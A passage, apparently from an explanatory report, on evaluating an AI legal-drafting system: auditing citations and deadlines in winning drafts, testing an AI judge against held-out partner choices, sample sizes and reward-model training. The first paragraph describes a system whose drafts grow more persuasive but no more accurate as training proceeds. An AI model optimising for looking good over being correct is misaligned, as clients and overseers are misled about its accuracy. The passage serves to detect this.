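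Known outcomes are also the best defence against drafts that the system has optimised to look good. Each month, a lawyer could check every citation and deadline in ten winning drafts, however long that takes. If the system's win rate rises from one version to the next but these checks find just as many errors, training has made the drafts more persuasive but no more accurate, which quick comparisons alone would not have shown.

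**AI judges tested on held-out expert choices.** The AI judge reads thousands of drafts that partners never see, so the firm needs to know when its judgments diverge from theirs. The firm tests the judge on pairs held out of training, showing each pair in both orders, and compares how often it agrees with partners to how often partners agree with each other. If two partners agree 75% of the time and the AI judge matches a partner 73% of the time, it is about as useful as another partner for sorting drafts. If it matches them only 60% of the time, as Fable 5 did with the safety researchers, it is not ready to work alone.

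Twenty pairs a month are too few for this test. After six months the firm will have 120, enough to estimate the AI judge's agreement to within about eight percentage points. But a judge that did well on early drafts may fail on later ones, because training will have shifted the drafts toward features that the judge overrates. The firm should therefore collect perhaps 100 pairs from each new version of the drafting system before adopting it. It should also use a different AI judge for testing than for training, since the judge used in training will tend to exaggerate the improvement.

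At 120 training pairs a month, the firm will have 1,440 after a year. That is probably too few to train a reward model from scratch, since the model of the Novartis chemists' preferences was still improving after 5,000 choices. The firm would do better to adjust an existing reward model. If it also trains on the held-out pairs and the known cases, it can no longer tell whether a better result on them means better memos.
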